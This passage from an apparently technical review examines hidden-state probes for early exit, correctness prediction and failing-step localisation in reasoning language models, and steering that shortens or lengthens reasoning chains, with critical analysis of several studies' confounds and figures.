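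Repeated checking also raises the risk of stopping too early. The rule stops at the first score above the threshold, so a noisy probe has twenty chances to exceed 0.9 by mistake in a chain with twenty intermediate answers. Even a probe that is calibrated over all answers can be overconfident about the ones that trigger an exit.

*LYNX* (2025) forces the model to answer at natural cue words in its reasoning, records whether each answer is acceptable, and trains a probe to predict this from the hidden states at those words. It then sets the stopping threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a separate set of examples to keep errors below a chosen rate. This guarantee holds even if the probe is poorly calibrated, as long as new problems resemble the examples used to set the threshold.

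### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Instead of asking whether an answer is right, a probe can try to predict which answer the model will eventually give. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The questions were multiple-choice, with four options each. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that take several steps. At each point in a chain, the researchers made three measurements:

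- A probe read the hidden states so far and gave a probability for each option.
- A forced answer came from cutting the chain, inserting the marker that ends the reasoning, and reading the model's own probabilities for the four letters.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the chain so far and named the option the model was leaning towards, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

The probe had to combine information from many tokens. A linear probe on one token's hidden state predicted the model's final answer 32 per cent of the time, averaged over all positions, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each earlier token before classifying, reached 88 per cent on MMLU. A linear probe was often enough for Zhang and colleagues, probably because they read the hidden state only where the model had just stated an answer.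 At an arbitrary token, such as one in the middle of a definition, the hidden state may not contain the model's leading answer at that point.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already strongly confident of its final answer but keeps writing without revealing this. Informally, they measure it as the difference in accuracy between the probe or forced answer and the text monitor. They don't mean that the model is deceiving anyone. Training gives it no reason to indicate early that it has reached an answer.

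On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began with low accuracy and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe and the monitor gained accuracy along the chain, where zero means the same pace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker. Smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains settled on their MMLU answers later than DeepSeek-R1 did, as one would expect if the same questions are harder for them.

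The setup somewhat exaggerates the gap between the probe and the monitor. The monitor had instructions not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, while the probe had to choose an option every time. On an easy recall question, anyone who knows the subject can predict the final answer from the question alone. An accurate early probe shows that the answer was available, but not that the rest of the chain had no chance of changing it.

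Words like "wait" are a partial check on whether later text is mere performance. Gemini marked the steps where a model backtracked, had a new insight or questioned its earlier reasoning. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout. These responses had 0.020 such turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. Turning points are therefore about twice as common when the model is uncertain, but they also occur in confident responses. A twofold difference doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that they appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

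The timing is even less clear. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's confidence as at other times. On GPQA-Diamond this pattern disappeared, and the results changed with the number of steps counted after a shift. A "wait" is some evidence that the question was hard for the model, but it doesn't mark the moment when the model's internal answer changes.

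*Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, reports that stopping each of DeepSeek-R1's chains at 95 per cent confidence saved 68 per cent of the tokens on MMLU and kept 96.7 per cent of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33 per cent of the tokens and kept 100.8 per cent of the accuracy, a gain of about one question. GPT-OSS used 61 per cent fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 94.9 per cent of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it used 26 per cent fewer and kept 98.2 per cent.

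If the full chains got 90 questions in 100 right, an early exit that kept 96.7 per cent of that accuracy would get 87 right, and the wrong answers would rise by 30 per cent, from 10 to 13. Goodfire notes that a model judged only on accuracy may be right to keep reasoning even when it is confident. The method takes its answer directly from the probe, which works for questions with four options but can't produce a proof or a program.

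### Deciding before any reasoning

If the answer is sometimes available from the first token, a developer could try to skip the reasoning altogether. Tan, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether early-exit methods can decide when to do this in *The Zero-Step Thinking*. They gave the model a ready-made thought, such as a statement that it had finished thinking, followed by the marker that ends the reasoning. From this, each method had to decide whether to accept a direct answer or let the model reason in full. This is harder than stopping partway, because the ready-made thought contains nothing about the problem.

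They compared nine approaches on three models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Two approaches were always reasoning and never reasoning. Others asked a model in words whether it needed to think or how confident it was. Three used numbers from inside the computation: Zhang and colleagues' probe, the entropy of a trial answer, and DEER, which has the model write a trial answer and combines the probabilities of the answer's tokens into a confidence score.

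Methods that asked in words worked badly. One of them, FlashThink, always selected full reasoning. With the 7-billion-parameter model on GPQA-Diamond, a rule based on the model's stated confidence got 29.3 per cent right, because it sent more than half the questions to a direct answer. Full reasoning got 47.5 per cent right and direct answers 19.2 per cent.

The probe scored 47.0 per cent on the same questions, but only because it accepted direct answers for just 6.6 per cent of them, which saved 3 per cent of the tokens. On the easier GSM8K, it saved 17 per cent and lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. These figures overstate how well the threshold-based methods would work in practice, because the researchers picked the best threshold by hand for each result and found that it varied unpredictably between tasks and models.

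Calibration worsened most. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's expected calibration error was 0.30 on GSM8K and 0.40 on AIME. Zhang and colleagues had measured 0.02 and 0.09 for a probe that read the same model's real intermediate answers. The reliability of the probe's score seems to depend on the model doing some of the work first.

### Fewer tokens, but how much less time?

Trial answers take time to generate, so a method can save tokens and still make the user wait longer. A probe avoids most of this cost. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *SpecExit*, went a step further and built the probe into a technique that many systems already use for speed. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens at once, and the large model checks them together, which is faster than writing them one by one. SpecExit adds three outputs to the draft model's last step. From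 a hidden state h, it computes

Wh = [W_tok h, W_conf h, W_prog h, W_rem h]

The first part scores the next token as usual. The other three are single numbers that estimate confidence, progress and the length of the remaining reasoning.

To make the training data, the researchers cut off each finished chain after every paragraph in turn and found the earliest point at which the model still gave its original answer, whether or not that answer was right. They discarded everything after that point. Progress here reaches 100 per cent when the answer is ready, whereas the progress labels described earlier also count rechecking.

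The three estimates are noisy, so the system smooths them, giving each new value a weight of 0.1 and the running average 0.9. Without smoothing, average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 86.3 to 80.4 per cent. At a paragraph break, the system ends the reasoning if confidence is above 0.8, progress is above 0.3 and fewer than 200 tokens seem to remain. Each signal is unreliable alone. Confidence saves the most tokens but stops too early on difficult problems, the estimate of remaining length is too low at the start of difficult problems, and progress fluctuates while the model reflects.

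The next table shows tokens and total running time for Qwen3-4B-Thinking as percentages of what the full chain needed:

| Benchmark | DEER: tokens | DEER: time | Speculative decoding alone: time | SpecExit: tokens | SpecExit: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68% | 148% | 90% | 46% | 49% |
| MATH-500 | 73% | 98% | 75% | 71% | 69% |
| AIME | 91% | 90% | 77% | 91% | 85% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 100% | 155% | 65% | 78% | 42% |

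On GSM8K, DEER wrote a third fewer tokens than the full chain but took about 50 per cent longer. SpecExit halved the time, though its accuracy fell from 95.3 to 93.8 per cent. On the other three benchmarks, it was at least as accurate as the full chain. But much of its speed comes from speculative decoding. On MATH-500, speculative decoding alone took 75 per cent of the full chain's time, and adding the exit rule reduced that only to 69 per cent. On AIME, SpecExit was slower than speculative decoding alone. SpecExit's headline figures, 66 per cent fewer tokens and a 2.5-fold speed-up, match the GSM8K results for a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Savings are smallest on the hardest problems, where chains are longest and a saving would help most.

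### Answers the model would have corrected

Stopping early can prevent a model from correcting a mistake, as one of Boppana and colleagues' examples shows. DeepSeek-R1 had to work out what a line of code prints in Python 3. It started from the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in option B climbed to 90 per cent. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the two versions and switched to another option, and the probe's prediction also changed. An exit threshold of 0.9 would have returned B. The probe had correctly identified the model's leading answer at the time, but that answer was not yet final.

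A stable answer isn't a reliable sign that the model can stop reasoning, either. Min and colleagues tested a rule called Answer Convergence, which ends the reasoning once consecutive trial answers agree. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, it cut token use by 91 per cent, but accuracy fell from 81.7 to 23.2 per cent. Their own method, PUMA, waits until new steps mostly repeat earlier ones and only then checks a trial answer. Across five models, it cut token use by 26 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

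Letting a model continue is also risky, because it can abandon a correct answer. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how often later attempts were wrong after an earlier attempt in the same chain had been right. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate was under 1 per cent on AIME problems and 13 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports a much steeper decline, with the chance of remaining correct falling to about 20 per cent after 100 further steps. Chains that continue that long probably involve harder problems, which may explain part of the difference.

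A perfect rule would stop the model after it has corrected its mistakes and before it returns to a wrong answer. *ThinkBrake* (2025) estimated the benefit by forcing Qwen3-4B-Thinking to answer at every sentence boundary and choosing the best boundary in hindsight. In mathematics, this gave an error rate of 6 per cent and used 54 per cent fewer thinking tokens. No real system can match that result, because choosing the best boundary requires knowing the correct answer. Some of the successes are also lucky guesses that the model would not have repeated, because there were so many boundaries to choose from.

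### Results on newer models

In November 2026, an audit by Nguyen and colleagues compared ten stopping methods on five newer models, replaying the same chains for each method. Two of the methods, Thought Calibration and TERMINATOR, train a predictor on hidden states, and both did badly. On mathematics and science, gpt-oss-20b was right 82 per cent of the time with full chains, 66 per cent with Thought Calibration and 45 per cent with TERMINATOR. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 31 per cent with Thought Calibration, which was worse than the 47 per cent it got with no reasoning at all, and to 57 per cent with TERMINATOR. Most failures in both methods came from stopping before the model had a reliable answer.

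The audit didn't test SpecExit or Zhang and colleagues' probe. It also retrained the two predictors on competition mathematics alone, so some of the loss may reflect poor transfer to science questions, which would fit the calibration errors above. DEER, which needs no training, did better. It scored 77 per cent for gpt-oss-20b and 69 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B, still well short of the full chains. The small losses in earlier papers came from probes and thresholds that suited the test problems, and a developer can't assume that losses will be as small for a new model.

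Inserting the end marker doesn't always end the reasoning. Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Spinning Wheels*, describe a middle stage of the chain in which a model forced to stop compensates by writing a longer answer, so they argue that the first correct answer isn't necessarily the right place to stop. Nguyen and colleagues searched the text after forced stops for new thinking markers and words such as "wait" and "hmm", and found them in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's early exits but almost never in gpt-oss-20b's. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote 25 per cent more tokens on AIME when told to skip its reasoning than when allowed to reason. A fair count of the tokens saved therefore has to include the answer as well as the chain.

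## Do probes reveal anything that the text and its length do not?

A probe can predict whether an answer will be right without detecting anything about the reasoning behind it. Hard questions produce longer chains and more mistakes, and the hidden states in a chain still carry information about the question. On problems of mixed difficulty, a probe that detects hard questions will score well, and so will a rule that predicts failure for long chains. If the probe detects only difficulty, a developer could get much the same estimate from the prompt, before the model does any reasoning.

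The text so far and the model's weights together determine every hidden state, so hidden states can't contain anything wholly separate from the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* uses this fact in a proof about what probes can recover. Any advantage a probe has comes from work that the model has already done on the text and that another reader would have to repeat. The size of the advantage therefore depends on how good the other reader is.

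### A prediction after four tokens

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained linear probes on the final layer of two 8-billion-parameter models to predict whether their answers would be right. The probes were trained after the first 4, 8, 16 and more tokens of each chain, up to 512, on 1,500 MATH problems, half of them easy (levels 1 and 2) and half hard (levels 4 and 5). The probe's AUROC was 0.84 after four tokens and stayed around 0.8 well past token 100. The baseline, which combined the length of the text so far with the entropy of the next token (a measure of how undecided the model is about what to write), had a best AUROC of 0.59, at token 8. The gap between the two was largest around token 32, at 0.39.

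Four tokens are barely the start of a sentence, so the probe is probably detecting something about the question. David's figures make it possible to estimate how much difficulty alone could explain. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1 per cent of the easy problems and 32.1 per cent of the hard ones. Imagine a classifier that knows only which half a problem comes from. About 73 per cent of the right answers are in the easy half and 82 per cent of the wrong ones are in the hard half, and for a score with only two values the AUROC is the average of those shares:

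AUROC = (0.73 + 0.82) / 2 ≈ 0.77

Predicting from this crude label alone gives most of the improvement from chance to an AUROC of 0.84. Within each half, the probe's AUROC after four tokens was lower, at 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones. By token 32, it had risen to 0.84 and 0.76. The rise is better evidence than the early scores because the question did not change between the two measurements. But each half still mixes two difficulty levels and many kinds of problem.

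The baseline was weaker than it looks. All the prefixes compared at token 8 are eight tokens long, so length can't help separate them, and nothing in the baseline measures difficulty. The labels are also a problem, because David stopped every response at 512 tokens, when 566 chains were still running. Qwen3-8B's solve rates imply about 620 wrong answers, so many of those may come from chains that were cut off before they finished.

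*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested how well a probe predicts whether reasoning will finish. With 200 chains, the probe had an AUROC of 0.615 at token 50, compared with 0.541 for surface statistics such as entropy and repetition. The difference of 0.074 is barely larger than the probe's margin of error, 0.066.

David does explain why the probe appears to become less accurate later in the chain. Chains for easy problems end early, so the later comparisons contain mostly hard problems. Within each difficulty group, the probe's accuracy hardly changes with position.

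### How to rule out simpler explanations

One remedy is to put the rival explanations into a baseline and measure what the hidden states add:

gain = AUROC(baseline and hidden states) − AUROC(baseline alone)

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how information in the prompt can inflate a probe's score. Suppose a benchmark mixes easy questions about events before the model's training ended with questions about later events. The model will get nearly all its right answers on the earlier questions, so a probe can score well by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper therefore trains a baseline on features of the prompt, including year, subject, length and keywords, and counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats this baseline.

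To control for length, researchers can compare chains of similar length. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) score a chain by how far its hidden states move from one token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that change them most. In reasoning models, correct chains tend to show more movement. Token count is also a competitive predictor of correctness, because these models write less on problems they solve. But for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, the movement score still predicted correctness among chains in the same length band. Length therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result, though problems in one band can still differ in difficulty.

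A tougher baseline is another model given the same text. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the first step of a chain reached 0.787, while a classifier based on counts of words and phrases in that step scored 0.197 lower. First steps that led to right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length. However, word counts capture little of what a sentence means. The classifier's input was also limited to the first step, while a hidden state can contain information about the question too, so part of the gap could again be due to the question's difficulty.

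Two other controls change the data instead of the baseline. Researchers can discard text that already states an answer, since a probe applied to such text may be checking an answer rather than predicting one. They can also have the model answer each question several times and compare its right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty fixed.

### The early signal with difficulty taken into account

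*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) applied all of these controls except the length bands, which are unnecessary with a fixed cut. "Proto-introspection" means only that a probe can predict from the hidden states how the computation will end. Kirin doesn't claim that the model itself has access to this information. The study tested Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token, on synthetic logic questions. Each question gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The question generator controls how many rules the proof needs, so difficulty is easy to measure.

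An earlier version of the experiment used everything before the line with the final answer. Kirin checked 1,557 responses from that version and found that 56 per cent had stated the correct conclusion before that line. The new version used only the first 48 tokens and dropped any response that had stated an answer within them.

On the first 599 questions, the result resembled David's, with a large lead over token confidence, the probability the model gave to the words it wrote. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and added six facts about each one to the baseline, including the length of the prompt and of the proof:

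| Questions | Baseline | Baseline alone | Hidden states alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 599, mixed difficulty | Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.243 |
| 1,164, harder | Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 |
| 1,164, harder | Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.053 |

Accounting for the question features removed about two-thirds of the gain on the harder questions, and the 95 per cent interval for the remaining gain runs from −0.006 to 0.109. Part of the drop may come from a fix to the method, because the earlier combined probe had compressed the baseline features to almost nothing. One of the six features is the correct option, which Kirin included because the hidden states contained it, but nobody would know it for a new question.

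However, the probe still scored the right answer above a wrong answer to the same question in 74 per cent of 73 pairs (interval 64 to 83 per cent). The baseline did so in 52 per cent, about what guessing would give.

These two results are compatible because they measure different comparisons. A probe's score can be divided roughly into a part that depends on the question and a part that depends on the attempt:

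score = question part + attempt part

The question part cancels when two answers to the same question are compared, so only the attempt part can separate them. When the questions differ, difficulty can easily outweigh the rest. Almost all the comparisons in AUROC are between answers to different questions. Kirin's held-out data had 676 right answers and 59 wrong ones, which makes 39,884 pairs, and only the 73 pairs above (0.2 per cent) share a question. Ranking all 73 correctly would barely change a probe's AUROC.

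David's result is compatible with these results. Correctness may well be predictable after four tokens, with much of the predictive information coming from the question. But the models and tasks differ too much to assume that accounting for question features would reduce David's lead by the same proportion as Kirin's. David also generated only one chain per problem, so chains for the same question cannot be compared.

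For the attempt part, the probe seems to detect early signs that the model is heading for a hasty answer. The wrong answer came sooner in 78 per cent of the 237 pairs in the whole harder set. The probe picked the right answer in 76 per cent of those pairs, but in only 52 per cent of the rest. The text shows these signs as well. A classifier based on words and short strings of characters, reading the same 48 tokens, picked the right answer in 75 per cent of the 73 pairs. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned for the task, did so in 72 per cent.

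The signal within questions is therefore real on this task, but the hidden states have no clear advantage in detecting it, and it may not generalize to other tasks or models. The probe's results were indistinguishable from guessing on GSM8K, where it picked the right answer in 53 per cent of 253 pairs, and on another version of the Ouro model, where it did so in 57 per cent of 102 pairs.

### Which steps matter?

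A probe might have a clearer advantage in judging single steps than in judging whether a whole chain is correct, since a step's importance depends on everything around it. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, using five reasoning models' correct chains on competition problems from MATH-500 and HARP. They treated a step as important if the model needed it to reach the right answer.

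The researchers first deleted steps that stated the answer and cut each chain at the earliest point from which the model could already answer correctly. They then removed steps one at a time, keeping a removal only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and could plausibly have written the shortened chain. They compared three orders of removal and judged an order better if it left fewer steps at the end. The first order was based on a measurement inside the model of how strongly each step influences the probability of later ones. The second came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the chain and ranked its steps, and the third was random.

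Averaged over the five models, removing steps in the internal order left 26 per cent of them on HARP and 24 per cent on MATH-500. Gemini's order left 38 and 37 per cent. A random order left 28 and 27 per cent, far less than Gemini's and close to the internal order. For one model on HARP, the random order left even less than the internal order. The random version had an advantage, because it tested every step for removal and took much longer to run. Even so, Gemini's order did worse than a random one, so the internal order's lead over Gemini's is weak evidence that the text lacks the information.

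The researchers labelled the most and least important steps, leaving out those in between, and trained probes, which are small networks, on each step's hidden states from all layers. On a balanced set, where guessing is right half the time, the probes were about 80 to 84 per cent accurate. Without the earlier part of the chain, their accuracy fell to between 57 and 76 per cent. Gemini reached at most 60 per cent, even when it could read the whole chain, including the later steps. ModernBERT, a smaller language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the labels, did better with context than without it but was still less accurate than the probe.

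The probes seem to detect whether a step can be removed, not just the internal measure that produced the labels. When Nikankin and colleagues trained probes on labels from the random order instead, accuracy was still 75 to 83 per cent.

Nikankin and colleagues may still have inflated their results by splitting the labelled steps at random, because a probe could score higher by recognising chains it had trained on. Kirin describes the same kind of leak as one of two errors that had inflated results in earlier work, and *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) avoids it by keeping all the responses to one prompt in the same group. Nikankin and colleagues also reported the best test accuracy from any point in training. Their comparison with Gemini was also uneven because the probe had learned from labelled examples, while Gemini received only written instructions.

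Perhaps the most informative result came from feeding one model's chains through a second model and training a probe on the second model's hidden states. For every pair of models the researchers tried, this probe predicted which steps the first model needed about as well as a probe on the first model itself. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes public information, which any model can extract from its input, from private information about a model's own state. In these terms, the importance of a step is mostly public information. Hidden states are a good way to extract it, probably better than the text classifiers in the study, but they don't reveal something that only the reasoning model could know.

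### Which step went wrong?

A developer who knows that an answer is wrong still has to decide what to do about it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* separates three kinds of failure by restarting the model from many points in a wrong chain, usually eight or sixteen times each, and recording how often it reaches the right answer:

- In a capability gap, the model almost never succeeds, even from the beginning.
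- In a near miss, it can still succeed from the end of the chain, so another attempt is worth making.
- In a single-step failure, it can succeed up to some step and almost never afterwards.

"Almost never" means a success rate of at most 10 per cent at that point and every later one. For example, if the rates from step 0 onwards are 50, 25, 0, 38, 0 and 0 per cent, the failing step is step 4 rather than step 2, because the rate rose to 38 per cent at step 3. For the larger of the study's two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion parameters, about 53 per cent of wrong chains were capability gaps, 38 per cent were single-step failures and 9 per cent were near misses.

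The researchers trained probes on three kinds of label. Before evaluating them, they decided that a probe would count as using the hidden states only if its AUROC beat the best baseline without hidden states by 0.05. For locating the failing step, the baseline used only the number of steps in the chain and always guessed the same fraction of the way through. A guess within two steps of the failing step counted as a hit. Failing steps tend to come late, at a median of 70 to 75 per cent of the way through the chain.

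| Training label | Task | Probe | Best rule without hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer right or wrong | Detect wrong answers (4B and 8B) | AUROC 0.81 | AUROC 0.78 and 0.77 |
| Success rate from each point | Locate the failing step (8B) | 43% | 50% |
| The failing step itself | Locate the failing step (4B) | 46% | 47% |

The rule for detecting wrong answers used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model verifies or backtracks and where the answer appears. At both sizes, the probe outperformed this rule by a statistically significant amount, but by less than the 0.05 margin. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised AUROC by about 0.04, so the hidden states do contain some information that these features miss.

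For the failing step, even the probe trained on that label did not beat the length rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five such probes gave a small advantage under one of two training settings, so the probes may pick up a little more than length. The labels are noisy because they depend on a handful of restarts, and a coding mistake caused the probes to often read hidden states from before the end of a step. A better probe may exist, but these results give developers no reason to use hidden states instead of counting steps.

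The wrong answers that the detection probe catches are also disproportionately those that another attempt might fix anyway. With a cutoff of 0.5, the 8-billion-parameter model's probe failed to flag 47 per cent of near misses, 80 per cent of capability gaps and 81 per cent of single-step failures. The probe was well calibrated overall, but because about 83 per cent of all the answers were right, a calibrated probe rarely scores an answer below 0.5.

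A second probe, trained partly on success rates, tended to rank the failures in the opposite order. The detection probe scored a single-step failure higher than a near miss 76 per cent of the time, while the second probe did so 40 per cent of the time, even though both used the same layers of the same model. We therefore can't assume that a probe's ranking of failures reflects how the model represents their severity.

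One internal measurement did pass the margin. A classifier that used a sparse approximation of the model's MLP layers separated problems with capability gaps from those with single-step failures at an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best baseline. For the smaller model, its lead was 0.049, just short of the margin. The classifier works only after a chain has ended in a wrong answer, so it could help a developer decide whether to try again but not when to stop the chain.

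### What a probe has to beat

A probe should count as reading the reasoning only if it improves on a baseline that already uses the question's difficulty, the text's length and the model's confidence in its words. It should also be able to rank attempts at the same question, using text that doesn't yet contain the answer. To show that the hidden states offer more than the text, it must also beat a capable model trained on the same passages and labels. In all of these tests, no question should appear in both the training and test sets. None of the probes above has passed all of them. Kirin's probe came closest to being tested in full. It passed the same-question test on one task but didn't beat the models trained on the text.

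A probe that fails these tests can still be useful. The early-exit probes in the previous section saved tokens whether their signal came from the reasoning or from the question. A probe that only matches a text reader may also use less compute. But a probe meant to catch reasoning hidden from the text must do better than a text reader.

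## Can changing hidden states make reasoning shorter?

Changing a model's hidden states while it writes can make it express less doubt, repeat itself less or finish sooner, whereas an early exit only cuts the chain of thought off. Steering along the progress and termination directions described earlier shortens chains. Other researchers have looked for directions tied to the length of the chain itself, or to patterns that lengthen it, such as hesitation.

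A chain of reasoning can get shorter without losing accuracy for three reasons. The model may have dropped redundant steps, such as a third derivation of a result it already had. It may have dropped checks that found nothing on the test problems but would have caught mistakes on others, which makes it less reliable. Or it may still do the same work across its layers without writing it down, which makes it harder to oversee.

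Accuracy only partly distinguishes these outcomes. If accuracy falls, either the model needed some of the missing text and did not make up for it with unwritten steps, or the change damaged the model. If accuracy holds, all three outcomes remain possible. To detect unwritten work, researchers would have to search the hidden states of the shortened chains for intermediate results that no longer appear in the text, and none of the experiments below does this.

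### Finding a length direction

Researchers usually compute a length direction from two averages, like other steering directions:

v = mean(h on long chains) − mean(h on short chains)

Adding a positive multiple of v to the hidden states should then lengthen the reasoning, and subtracting it should shorten it. Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, computed such a direction for three models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains. They collected each model's answers to 1,000 GSM8K problems and classed chains with more than 1,000 tokens as long and those with fewer than 100 as short. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each chain, then over the chains in each group.

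Chains of 1,000 tokens probably involve harder problems, more doubt and more detailed working than chains of 100 tokens, so v includes these differences as well as the difference in length.

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for a length direction in the hidden state at the marker that opens the reasoning, before the model had written anything. They compared questions instead of chains, subtracting the average hidden state for level 1 MATH problems from the average for each of the four harder levels. The four vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Some similarity is inevitable because all four subtract the same average, but unrelated averages would reach only about 0.5. The vectors also grew longer with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens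 the harder problems took. The researchers steered the model with the average of the four vectors.

### Does a model plan the length of its reasoning?

Sheng and colleagues trained a linear regression on the same hidden state to predict how many reasoning tokens the model would write. They did this for models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using 90 per cent of the MATH problems for training and the rest for testing. The correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8 at the later layers. For one model it was 0.84, which means that the prediction accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation in length (0.84² ≈ 0.71).

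Sheng and colleagues conclude that models plan the length of their reasoning in advance. But harder problems need longer reasoning, so the group's probe, like the correctness probes, may mostly detect difficulty.

The probe's forecast can be useful even if it isn't a plan the model follows. The researchers took 100 everyday questions and made a second version of each, using an attack that provokes overthinking. The probe predicted much longer reasoning for the altered questions, so a developer could use it to send such requests to a cheaper model before any reasoning begins.

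### Steering the length up and down

To test whether their vector affects reasoning length, Sheng and colleagues multiplied it by λ, between −0.2 and 0.2, and added the result to the hidden states at every layer and every token. Each layer passes its hidden state to the next, so the additions accumulate, which may be why a fifth of the vector can have a large effect. The table gives the average number of tokens and the accuracy for two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains (here called R1-Qwen). In the code task, from LiveCodeBench, the model has to work out what a program returns.

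| λ | R1-Qwen, GPQA-Diamond | QwQ, GPQA-Diamond | R1-Qwen, code | QwQ, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 266 / 17.4% | 6,490 / 48.4% | 231 / 52.1% | 1,054 / 93.7% |
| −0.1 | 1,613 / 19.1% | 7,368 / 59.4% | 502 / 58.5% | 1,284 / 96.5% |
| −0.05 | 4,696 / 44.7% | 7,473 / 59.8% | 827 / 68.6% | 1,440 / 98.4% |
| 0 | 5,881 / 55.8% | 8,088 / 60.6% | 1,202 / 79.5% | 1,682 / 99.1% |
| 0.1 | 6,810 / 59.8% | 8,763 / 60.2% | 2,318 / 90.0% | 2,202 / 99.3% |
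| 0.2 | 7,274 / 54.3% | 9,863 / 55.9% | 3,466 / 86.0% | 2,927 / 98.5% |

With a moderate change to its hidden states (λ = −0.1), QwQ writes 9 per cent fewer tokens on GPQA-Diamond and loses about one percentage point of accuracy. R1-Qwen loses 11 points at half that strength. At λ = −0.2, R1-Qwen gets only 17 per cent of the questions right, less than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Skipping checks wouldn't lower accuracy below chance, so a change this strong must be damaging the model's ability to answer.

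These losses in accuracy show that the direction removes some useful reasoning, and that the model does not make up for all of it within its layers.

Longer reasoning sometimes helped. R1-Qwen's accuracy on the code task reached 93.6 per cent at λ = 0.15, so its ordinary chains were probably too short for that task. On AIME 2024, positive steering raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 61 to 67 per cent, a difference of fewer than two problems in 30. The direction did not always control length. On GPQA-Diamond, strong steering either way shortened the same model's output, from 6,366 tokens without steering to 886 at λ = −0.2 and 5,137 at λ = 0.2.

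The steering changed the number of reasoning tokens, but the answers that followed stayed about the same length. The model therefore didn't just move its working into the answer, as it can when a developer forces it to stop reasoning. When Sheng and colleagues doubled the raw score of the marker that ends the reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on MATH-500 shrank from 3,393 to 1,013 tokens, but its answers grew from 386 to 5,795 tokens and its accuracy fell from 92 to 56 per cent.

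Subtracting the vector also raises the end marker's score. Sheng and colleagues argue that this rise results from the model's plan and does not by itself shorten the reasoning, since directly scaling the score worked so badly. The comparison is weak because a token's probability depends only on the differences between scores, so the effect of doubling one score depends on where zero happens to lie. Adding a fixed bonus to the marker's score would be a fairer comparison.

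On easy questions, the tokens that steering removes do seem unnecessary. Negative steering greatly reduced the tokens used on general-knowledge questions and the easiest MATH-500 problems without lowering accuracy. In one example, R1-Qwen had to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. Without steering, it grouped the numbers into 50 pairs worth −1 each, got −50, and then confirmed this by two more methods, using 2,253 tokens in all. With steering, it wrote out the pairing argument and stopped. The text still contains every step it needed, so nothing here suggests that the model did part of the reasoning without writing it down. However, the omitted text checked the answer, and it was redundant only because the first method was right.

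### Chains that are already too short

Sun, Yan and Weng were more concerned with hasty answers than with overthinking. In the models they studied, the shortest reasoning chains were less accurate than average, even though short chains should come from easy problems. On the hardest MATH problems, the gap was about 20 per cent.

They added their length direction, multiplied by values between −0.08 and 0.08, at every layer and tested the models on 200 GSM8K problems and 140 of the hardest MATH problems. Shortening the reasoning lowered the accuracy of all three models on both sets. Lengthening it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K by about 10 per cent but lowered the smallest model's by as much, and it did not consistently help on the MATH problems. When they steered one layer at a time, steering the middle layers changed the length most.

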